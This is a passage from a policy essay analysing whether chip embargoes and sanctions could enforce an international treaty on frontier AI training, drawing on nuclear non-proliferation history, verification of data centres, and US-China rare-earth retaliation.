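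News since then suggests slow progress. In October 2026 a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, unveiled a light source that it says uses 90% Chinese parts. The source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts, and a weaker source prints fewer wafers an hour. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, the South Korean engineer Ahn Jin-ho, suspected that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that US restrictions were pointless.

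ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says the lack of EUV machines has left China's advanced chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026). Fouquet has an interest in saying so, because ASML wants to keep selling China its older machines. But ASML took eighteen years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. China should need less time because it knows the method works, so working chips around 2030 and a reliable machine some years later seem plausible. ASML expects to deliver about 65 EUV machines in 2026 alone, so the first Chinese machine would not close the gap in output.

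A state that wanted AI chips for its security might still use an EUV machine too poor for any company to buy, and accept that many of the chips would be defective. SMIC already sells 7-nanometre chips although fewer than half of those it makes reportedly work, compared with about 90% at TSMC.

### If all the suppliers refused, or one left

If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and China all refused to sell, no other country could build a project that kept up with the frontier as it advanced. That includes rich countries such as Saudi Arabia, France and Britain as well as Iran and North Korea. Russia and India have good engineers, but neither can make an advanced processor or the memory to go with it. Khan's customers could learn to make a centrifuge, which has about a hundred parts, but an EUV machine has about 100,000. The embargo would be much weaker against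 a state that only wanted to exceed the draft treaty's limit, since 100,000 H100s can reach it in seven hours.

A smaller supplier that stayed outside the regime would not necessarily be able to build frontier AI. The Netherlands has ASML but no factory that makes AI processors, and ASML needs Zeiss's mirrors. Taiwan has TSMC but imports most of its high-bandwidth memory and nearly all its fuel. South Korea could get furthest, because Samsung makes both processors and memory and already owns EUV machines. It would still depend on ASML for parts and on the United States for protection, as it did in 1975. But each of these states could withhold its own product in return, and the coalition could not quickly replace ASML or TSMC.

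An embargo by every other country could not stop the United States, because its companies already own most of the world's AI chips. It would only slow further growth. China has fewer chips but can make every part except the EUV machine, and it can make processors without one. Its engineers could probably also keep their existing machines running. Fouquet told an American official in November 2026 that Chinese chip factories would carry on even if ASML withdrew its service staff, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026). China's suppliers also depend on China, since ASML's optics rely heavily on Chinese rare earths.

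## AI in the civilian economy and the problem of targeting sanctions

An embargo on AI chips would also harm people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Nuclear embargoes mostly avoided this problem. A centrifuge hall only enriches uranium, so refusing to sell Iran centrifuge parts did not harm its banks or hospitals. A country with nuclear power stations can manage without such a hall, because it can buy reactor fuel abroad.

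A data centre is much harder to single out for sanctions, because the same chips can check card payments for fraud, read hospital scans and join a training run, all in one day. In 2026 xAI rented out all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic, and satellite photographs would not have shown the change.

Civilian use of AI is already widespread. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites China's internet registry, which put the country's generative AI users at over 700 million in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. The compute not used by these five went to smaller developers, cloud customers,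 models for biology and robotics, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. The five developers' share also includes the compute used to answer their customers' questions.

Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute would rise from about 20% to 80% within five years if the two companies keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total triples. This would not make sanctions easier to target, because many banks and hospitals would by then rely on those companies' models.

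### What a sanction would have to identify

A narrow sanction would punish only the forbidden training, so someone would have to detect that training. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their top speed, would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 70 hours and could serve ordinary customers for the other 99% of the year.

The amount of computing would not give the project away either. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token. If 700 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, or roughly 750 English words, on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the daily total would be

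700 million × 1,000 × 2 × 37 billion ≈ 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP

At that rate, less than three weeks of ordinary use takes as many operations as the banned training run.

| Sanction | What the senders must identify | Who else it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on one AI company | The company and its fronts | Its customers |
| Ban on renting chips for large training runs | What each customer does with the chips | Few others, if it works |
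| Cap on chips rented to a country's companies | Who owns each customer | Any company that needs many chips |
| Chip embargo | Where each chip ends up | Everyone who needs new chips |
| Cut-off from foreign models | Where each user is | Everyone who relies on those models |
| General trade ban | Where goods are going | The whole population |

The broader sanctions generally require less knowledge of what the target is doing with its chips. Washington's November 2026 rule is of the third kind because it counts the chips available to Chinese-owned customers at a data centre, regardless of how those customers use them. The draft treaty would start with the fourth kind. Scher and colleagues would also require approval before members sold outside states other advanced chips, including ones not designed for AI. They would let outside states rent supervised chips in member countries, which would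 spare some civilian users, but they suggest that members could also cut off these rentals and access to AI models.

### Harm to civilians

Broad sanctions can lose support because of the suffering they cause, as happened with the UN embargo on Iraq, which began in 1990 and covered almost all trade. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian program in Baghdad resigned in protest, in 1998 and 2000. In 2002 the Security Council began letting in most civilian goods and reviewing only those on a list of possible dual-use items. A 1999 survey that suggested half a million extra child deaths had done much to turn opinion against the embargo. Later surveys found no such rise, and researchers concluded in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the figures. The target of a broad sanction can therefore weaken the coalition behind it by exaggerating the harm.

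A chip embargo should harm civilians much less than that. Chips already in the country keep working, so a hospital would keep the AI it has but miss out on better systems. Losing access to a foreign model would do harm sooner, because a clinic that sends its scans abroad for analysis would lose the service the same day.

There are already small signs that chip restrictions hurt companies that use AI. After Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, an industry analyst told Tao that companies planning to run existing models on them would have to change their plans. The draft treaty would allow its members to run existing models. The analyst also expected those companies to switch to Chinese chips sooner, though Tao was writing for the state-run Global Times, which has reason to play down the damage.

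### Lost sales and lobbying

Companies that lose sales to sanctions are usually better organised than civilians who lose services. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, warned in 2023 that export controls could hurt the industry without making the country safer. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student essay that recounts this warning, borrows the political scientist William Norris's test that a state imposing sanctions has leverage only if it needs the trade less than its target does.

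By that test, Washington's position has improved. China, including Hong Kong, provided about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, or 13%. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, or 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue. Nvidia has since stopped these sales and left revenue from Chinese data centres out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

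Nvidia still fought hard for those sales, probably because of the potential market, which its co-founder Jensen Huang put at $50 billion in May 2025, about 11% of what Nvidia now earns in a year. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's top lawyer spoke several times a day to government officials, including the commerce secretary. One quarter's licensed sales were worth 240 times the $10 million spent on lobbying. Nvidia has also set up a political action committee, which can give money to candidates (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*).

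Nvidia's case rests on the national interest as well as profit. Huang (2026) argues in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, written for a Senate committee, that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. This reliance would also preserve Washington's leverage, but a company that makes this argument will usually oppose using that leverage.

Washington relaxed its controls in 2025 and 2026, but it is hard to say how much the lobbying contributed, because Washington also wanted rare earths from China. By December the smuggling scandal had turned senators against the company. In the transcript that Hendrix published, the committee's Republican chairman and its leading Democrat both accuse the company of endangering national security. Lobbying probably lowers q, a target's estimate of its chance of facing lasting sanctions, but a scandal can raise it again.

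An AI regime could make the problem worse by making outside states more valuable to chip companies just when the coalition needed those companies to refuse to sell to them. Members would stop their own largest training runs, so chip companies would lose some of their best customers at home. If Nvidia's sales outside China halved, a $50 billion Chinese market would be worth more than a fifth of what remained.

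### What the target gives up by complying

Civilian use gives the target another reason to build. In the earlier formula, the government with a modest prize held back because it expected to gain $50 billion from its project and lose $75 billion to sanctions. Suppose its data centre would also provide $30 billion worth of services to banks, hospitals and offices, whether or not the frontier model succeeded. The expected gain would then be $80 billion, more than the expected loss, so the government would build.

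The coalition can undo this by offering the same services without the forbidden training. Building gives the government a net gain of $5 billion, and complying is worth $30 billion multiplied by r, the chance that the coalition keeps its promise. The government therefore complies as long as it thinks r is greater than one in six.

The draft treaty makes this kind of offer by letting members keep running existing models. The offer is worth much less to a government that expects most of the civilian benefit to come from better models, because it would have to give up that growth. In China, where 700 million people already use AI, a large share of the population might notice the loss.

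### Civilian nuclear power as a restraint

The nuclear record is a strong argument that civilian use of a technology helps the states imposing sanctions. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller tested whether nuclear power spreads the bomb, looking at countries from 1954 onwards, and found little sign that it does. Experts have feared since the 1940s that it would, because it trains engineers and gives a country an excuse to buy sensitive equipment.

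| | With nuclear power | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, counting only working reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Countries that got the bomb, of those that tried | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence reports that underestimated a weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Reports that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
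| Years of a weapons program in which the United States imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The difference in the second row, which seems to support the old fear, was no longer statistically significant once Miller accounted for countries that build reactors also being richer and more industrial. So few countries have sought nuclear weapons that the test could have missed a moderate effect. Still, 28 countries had nuclear power programs and never pursued a weapon.

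Miller thinks political obstacles cancelled out the technical help from nuclear power. One obstacle was detection, because a nuclear power program buys from foreign companies, has large buildings that spies can watch and usually accepts inspections. But among 60 declassified intelligence reports on 15 countries, those about states with nuclear power were right only slightly more often, 37% of the time compared with 33% for the others. Nuclear power changed the usual mistake from missing a weapons program to exaggerating it.

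The other obstacle was dependence on foreign fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss the American demands about their nuclear research, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

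Sweden came to depend on American nuclear fuel almost by accident. It had planned to make plutonium for bombs as a by-product of nuclear power. By 1963 its officials had worked out that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper, but Sweden would have to buy that fuel from the United States and accept inspections. Washington had kept the price low to encourage this choice. In Japan, the nuclear industry became an obstacle to building a weapon. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb because it might disrupt their plans for spent fuel.

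Miller calls these easy cases because the countries involved were all friendly with the United States. The restraint failed in the four countries that acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear power. France chose reactors that needed no foreign fuel, and Washington never threatened it with sanctions. South Africa expected to stay under sanctions anyway because of apartheid. India and Pakistan faced penalties that the United States later waived.

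### How far this carries over to AI

The argument about dependence applies well to a state that runs its economy on foreign models, because a company can shut off access to its model immediately, while a reactor can run for a year or more before it needs new fuel. A state that owns its chips and has downloaded a model's weights would have more time before a cutoff hurt its economy. Businesses that rely on foreign AI might also oppose a frontier project that put their supply at risk, as Japan's nuclear industry opposed building a bomb.

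China is more like France than Sweden. Beijing has already decided not to rely on American chips, so low prices will not tempt it as they tempted Sweden.

The nuclear precedent is less useful for detection. Chip purchases leave records, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. But analysts would learn very little from finding one more data centre, whereas finding a nuclear power station in a country with few of them helped analysts decide where to look. No inspectors yet check what civilian data centres do, so a state could hide a training run among ordinary uses. Analysts who know this may become too suspicious, as they often were about countries with nuclear power. If a coalition sanctioned a state over a training run that never happened, other governments would have less reason to expect compliance to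 protect them.

Nuclear power did not restrain anyone by itself either. Governments spent decades attaching conditions to reactors and fuel, and the United States did not require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear sites until 1978. Miller also worried that this leverage was shrinking, because American companies had won contracts for only four of the 60 reactors then under construction. An AI coalition would have to set its conditions while its members still dominated the market.

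### Peaceful use and supervised chips

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. As Miller notes, this can include enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a member can lawfully build much of what it would need for a bomb. Iran cited this right to defend its centrifuges.

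Scher and colleagues would let members use supervised chips, an arrangement they compare to this system. Their plan is stricter about chipmaking machines, which even a member could buy only if the whole Executive Council agreed. This avoids the treaty's weakness over enrichment plants but makes the offer less generous, because most members would depend on American and Chinese approval for as long as they belonged.

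Nuclear inspectors mainly track material. They measure a country's declared uranium and plutonium, seal containers, and look for signs that some has gone missing or that an undeclared plant exists. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material requires further enrichment, which leaves traces. In early 2023, inspectors found uranium particles enriched to almost 84% at an Iranian plant that was supposed to stop at 60%.

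Inspectors would have to check what chips are being used for, because a chip used last week for a banned training run looks the same as one used to read hospital scans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests first setting aside hardware that could not support a large training run, such as personal computers, and then checking the rest. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips can rule out training, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could also measure power use, ask operators to declare each job, and repeat some jobs to check the declarations.

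It would be harder to make sure that nobody was using existing models for forbidden AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would read users' requests and the models' answers. Hospitals and banks would have good reason to resist this. Running a model takes so few chips that the software would work only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant cluster. No check on chip use can reveal what happens in a secret data centre.

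The inspectors would also have many sites to cover. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, enough for 2,000 data centres of 10,000 each. The draft treaty would cover any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s.

If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, the draft would require its owner to switch it off. A country that had kept its promises could then lose the civilian services it had joined to get. Better monitoring built into the chips would reduce that risk, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a secure version would take two to five years to develop. Until then, a government considering the offer would have to allow for losing those services because inspectors were honestly unsure, as well as because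 the coalition acted in bad faith.

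## Great powers as outside states: size, retaliation and coalitions

South Korea, Taiwan and Libya each produced less than half a percent of the world's output when they gave in to American pressure over their nuclear programs. The United States and China, the two states best able to build frontier AI outside a regime, together produce more than 40% of the world's output.

### Who could defect

The table ranks seven states roughly by their ability to build a frontier model. Their exports of goods and services in 2024, as a share of national output, give a rough idea of how much a trade ban would hurt them.

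| State | Position in AI | Exports, share of output | What it could withhold in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading companies, most of the world's AI chips | 11% | Chips, cloud computing, dollars, military protection |
| China | Models months behind, its own weaker chips | 20% | Rare earths, magnets, electronics |
| South Korea | Makes memory and processors with Dutch machines | 44% | Memory chips |
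| Saudi Arabia | Money and electricity, imported chips | About 30% | Oil, investment |
| France | Money and engineers, imported chips | 34% | Little on its own |
| India | Engineers, imported chips | 21% | A large market, medicines |
| Russia | Weak models, smuggled chips | 22% | Oil, gas, fertiliser |

Among the great powers, the United States has the least to lose from a trade ban. China exports about the same share of its output as India or Russia, so its level of trade alone would not protect it, but it can make AI chips under an embargo and hurt the countries that sanction it. North Korea has even less trade to lose than the United States but could not pay for a frontier project.

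None of the nuclear cases is a precedent for sanctions on this scale. The next table gives each country's share of world output and goods exports, in round figures at market exchange rates.

| Country | Year | Share of world output | Share of world goods exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1975 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Taiwan | 1976 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Pakistan | 1979 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| India | 1998 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
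| Libya | 2003 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Iran | 2011 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| North Korea | 2016 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| China | 2024 | 17% | 15% |
| United States | 2024 | 26% | 8% |

China's share is about five times the combined share of the seven nuclear targets, on either measure. The United States began easing its penalties on India, the largest of the seven, within months. China tested its first bomb in 1964, fourteen years into an American trade embargo.

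### Russia since 2022

Russia is larger than any of the nuclear targets, with about 2% of world output in 2021. After it invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut off much of its trade. Seven months later President Putin called up 300,000 reservists and claimed four more Ukrainian regions. The economy shrank by a little over 1% in 2022, then grew by more than 4% in 2024 on military spending and on oil sales to India and China.

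The sanctions made the war more expensive. Russia had to sell its oil at a discount and pay more for imported electronics, and its central bank raised interest rates to 21% in late 2024. But in 2025, more than three years after the invasion, Russia was still fighting and demanding territory it had not captured.

The coalition sanctioning Russia survived Russian retaliation. Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to Europe in 2022, and European gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level. The European Union still renewed its sanctions every six months, which takes a unanimous vote. Governments will apparently bear high costs when they feel threatened themselves, so a coalition sanctioning a state over frontier AI would need members who felt threatened by that state's data centres.

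### China's rare earth controls

The clearest recent test of retaliation by a great power came in 2025 and involved rare earths, metals used in products such as lasers, car motors and missiles. China makes about 90% of the permanent magnets that contain them, according to *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. China built up this position partly so that it could retaliate. The report quotes a 2020 speech in which President Xi called for tightening other countries' dependence on China to create "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against anyone who cut off its supplies.

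On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, China began requiring a licence to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within a week American tariffs on most Chinese goods had risen to 145%. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week.

The United States and China cut their tariffs in May, but China was slow to issue the licences. The United States then blocked sales of chip design software to China. In June it agreed to lift that restriction in return for faster licences, and in July it allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again.

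In late September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China replied on 9 October by adding five more rare earths to its export controls and claiming authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of its value. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation of the main order, notes that this covered semiconductor and AI components in particular. The United States had long controlled foreign-made chips in the same way.

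Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but three weeks later he and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year and, according to Fortune (2025), ended its investigations of American chip companies. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year and cut its tariffs by ten percentage points.

The truce has held through 2026, but only just:

- **April controls.** China still requires licences for the first seven rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).
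- **June.** After the Pentagon blacklisted Chinese companies, China restricted exports to ten American firms, including the rare earth producer MP Materials (Kok (2026), in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). It also limited 46 firms' access to government contracts, as Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, reported.
- **November.** China extended its suspension of the October controls by just two months, to 10 January 2027. It called Washington's new limits on renting and reselling chips "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026), but did not retaliate at once.

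On 24 November, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) quotes a Chinese scholar who says Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

With its rare earth controls, China had in effect sanctioned the world's largest economy, and it won concessions within months. Great powers are therefore not immune to economic pressure. But China asked Washington only to reverse recent measures, which was easy for Trump to do. The United States kept its ban on selling China the best AI chips and later added new restrictions. The US tariffs were also hurting American importers and investors, so the rare earth controls were probably not the only reason for the retreat.

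China's leverage has limits too. The commission points out that when China blocks exports, Chinese companies lose sales and customers have a reason to look elsewhere. After China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, Japan took about fifteen years to reduce its dependence on Chinese supplies from over 90% to 60%. The Pentagon has bought $400 million of shares in the rare earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines take more than sixteen years on average to go from discovery to production, so an AI coalition formed soon would still face the threat of a Chinese export cutoff.

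Retaliation can also hurt countries outside the dispute. China imposed its rare-earth export controls in response to American measures, but the European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) reports that they also hurt European industry. If an AI coalition sanctioned China, members with little interest in AI might lose their supply of rare-earth magnets and press the others to lift the sanctions.

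### Who depends more on whom

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. Its analysts used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A chip goes into a circuit board, the board into a car and the car into a delivery company's fleet, so the tables show how much of the economy ultimately relies on chips. The analysts then modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a break in trade between the two powers.

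According to Finviz, an older report, written for the American chip industry in 2022, similarly suggested that a blockade of Taiwan could cut output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China.

The ratio of 2.7 comes from input-output tables, which describe past purchases and so predict poorly how companies will adapt by finding new suppliers or redesigning products. The estimate also covers the whole economy, including cars and washing machines, whereas an embargo limited to AI chips would affect far less of it. Finally, the ratio measures economic damage, not a government's willingness to endure it.

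The balance is reversed for some chipmaking materials. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* finds that China generally depends on its suppliers less than the United States does. Ordinary trade figures also understate American reliance on China because they miss Chinese parts inside goods from other countries (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023, *Hidden Exposure*). Chinese equipment and materials make up a little over 5% of what American chipmakers buy (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*), but a factory can stop if it lacks a single item.

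Each power can therefore hurt the other, and the US government already takes this into account. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep the United States from committing fully to strict technology controls. That reluctance lowers q, the term in the earlier formula for China's estimate of the chance that sanctions will come and last.

### A coalition of middle powers

One proposal would start without the superpowers. Middle-sized countries would sign a binding agreement that takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict purchases of AI services from them.

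If a state outside the agreement crossed a series of red lines in AI research, members would escalate from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would fix the penalty for each red line in advance, so the target would know what to expect, and impose it together, so the target could not easily single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

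The threshold is reachable in theory. The European Union and India together have about 21% of world output and 23% of the population. Reaching it without India is much harder, because the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have around 30% of output but only 9% of the population.

A coalition that barely passed the threshold would have limited power over the United States. The EU and India bought about $750 billion of American goods and services in 2024, worth roughly 2.5% of American output. If all those sales disappeared, the losses would take almost seven years to reach the $5 trillion expected gain in the earlier example of a government with a decisive prize. The same buyers bought Chinese goods worth about 3.4% of China's output. Lost imports would add to the damage, but Iraq withstood far greater damage from sanctions.

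Some middle powers have more leverage through the chip supply chain than through their markets. The Netherlands controls the supply of EUV machines, and South Korea controls most of the supply of high-bandwidth memory. If both countries joined, the coalition could slow the production of new AI chips for either superpower. The drafters also expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because eventually each superpower could badly damage the other by joining, and neither would want to be the last one outside.

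Critics of the proposal doubt that the coalition would survive that long, because Washington could pressure its members one at a time. The response to Trump's 2025 tariffs supports this view. Japan, the EU and South Korea made separate deals within about a week of one another, and each accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States. The EU had prepared retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods but suspended them. South Korea also relies on American troops, which makes it a doubtful member of any coalition against the United States.

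China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A coalition that relied on ASML, which is also based in the Netherlands, would depend on the same government.

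The drafters accept that this is a good objection and that the first version of their proposal doesn't deal with it. They suggest very heavy penalties for members who defect, which might deter a small member but would also make governments more reluctant to sign, and imposing them would set members against each other. Their better answer is that members must be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expects superintelligence to wipe out its people or put them under permanent American control would have little to gain from a favourable trade deal.

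Their larger concession is that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is close and is willing to accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. They think isolation could still slow the program and give middle powers time to prepare a military threat.

### If both powers join

If both powers joined the regime, as Scher and colleagues propose, an outside state would have nowhere to buy a large number of AI chips and would risk losing its two most important trading partners. Sanctions could then deter most of the states that depend on the two powers, as American threats probably deterred nuclear programs after 1976.

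The coalition would be much weaker if either power protected a friendly state, as Russia has protected North Korea. It would also struggle to stop small breaches by states that already own enough chips.

Sanctions would do less to keep the two leading AI states, the United States and China, in the regime. Each could threaten to cut off something the other needs, and the rare earth truce suggests such threats can settle limited disputes. But the two governments have been renewing parts of that truce for only weeks at a time. If they renewed an AI agreement for such short periods, each would have reason to prepare for its collapse.

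The United States and China are still far from such an agreement. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

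### If only one joins

If the United States and its allies joined the regime and China did not, sanctions would be unlikely to stop China from building frontier AI, but withholding chips could slow it. Rhodium Group describes an argument, common among supporters of strict controls, that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too.

Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 the United States will have twelve times as much compute as China under strict controls and six times as much under looser ones. These figures give a rough estimate of the delay if the two countries' largest training runs differ by the same ratio, American runs then grow no larger, and China's compute doubles every year.

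| Yearly gain from better algorithms | China catches up from a sixfold gap | From a twelvefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 12 months | 17 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 27 months |

Strict controls would add only about half a year. China might catch up sooner, since its models are much closer to American models than its chips are to American chips. Half a year could be useful if researchers were about to solve a safety problem, but the coalition could not plan on a long pause.

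American allies would also have to give up sales to China. Long (2025) estimates in *Decoupling Risks* that American firms would lose $77 billion of chip sales in the first year of a complete break with China, while firms in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan would gain a total of $62 billion. Long's think tank opposes the controls, but allies would still have an incentive to keep selling, because any that did would profit from the others' restraint.

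If China joined and the United States stayed out, the coalition would have even less to withhold. Without Chinese magnets, Korean memory chips and Dutch chipmaking machines, American computing would grow more slowly, but existing data centres would keep running. Fear of AI among American voters or officials would be more likely than sanctions to change the government's policy.

### If neither joins

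If the United States and China both stayed outside the regime, a coalition of middle powers could restrain its own members and perhaps slow the production of new chips. It could not rely on Nvidia to refuse sales to non-members, and both superpowers would have reason to attack the coalition economically. Sanctions would mainly make the AI race more expensive for the United States and China, which could both afford the extra cost.

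Such a coalition could be more useful if one superpower wanted to stop but feared that the other would not. It could promise to side with whichever superpower joined first, so that the first to join gained allies and the other lost suppliers. It would have to make this promise while both governments still thought they had more to lose from isolation than to gain from superintelligence.
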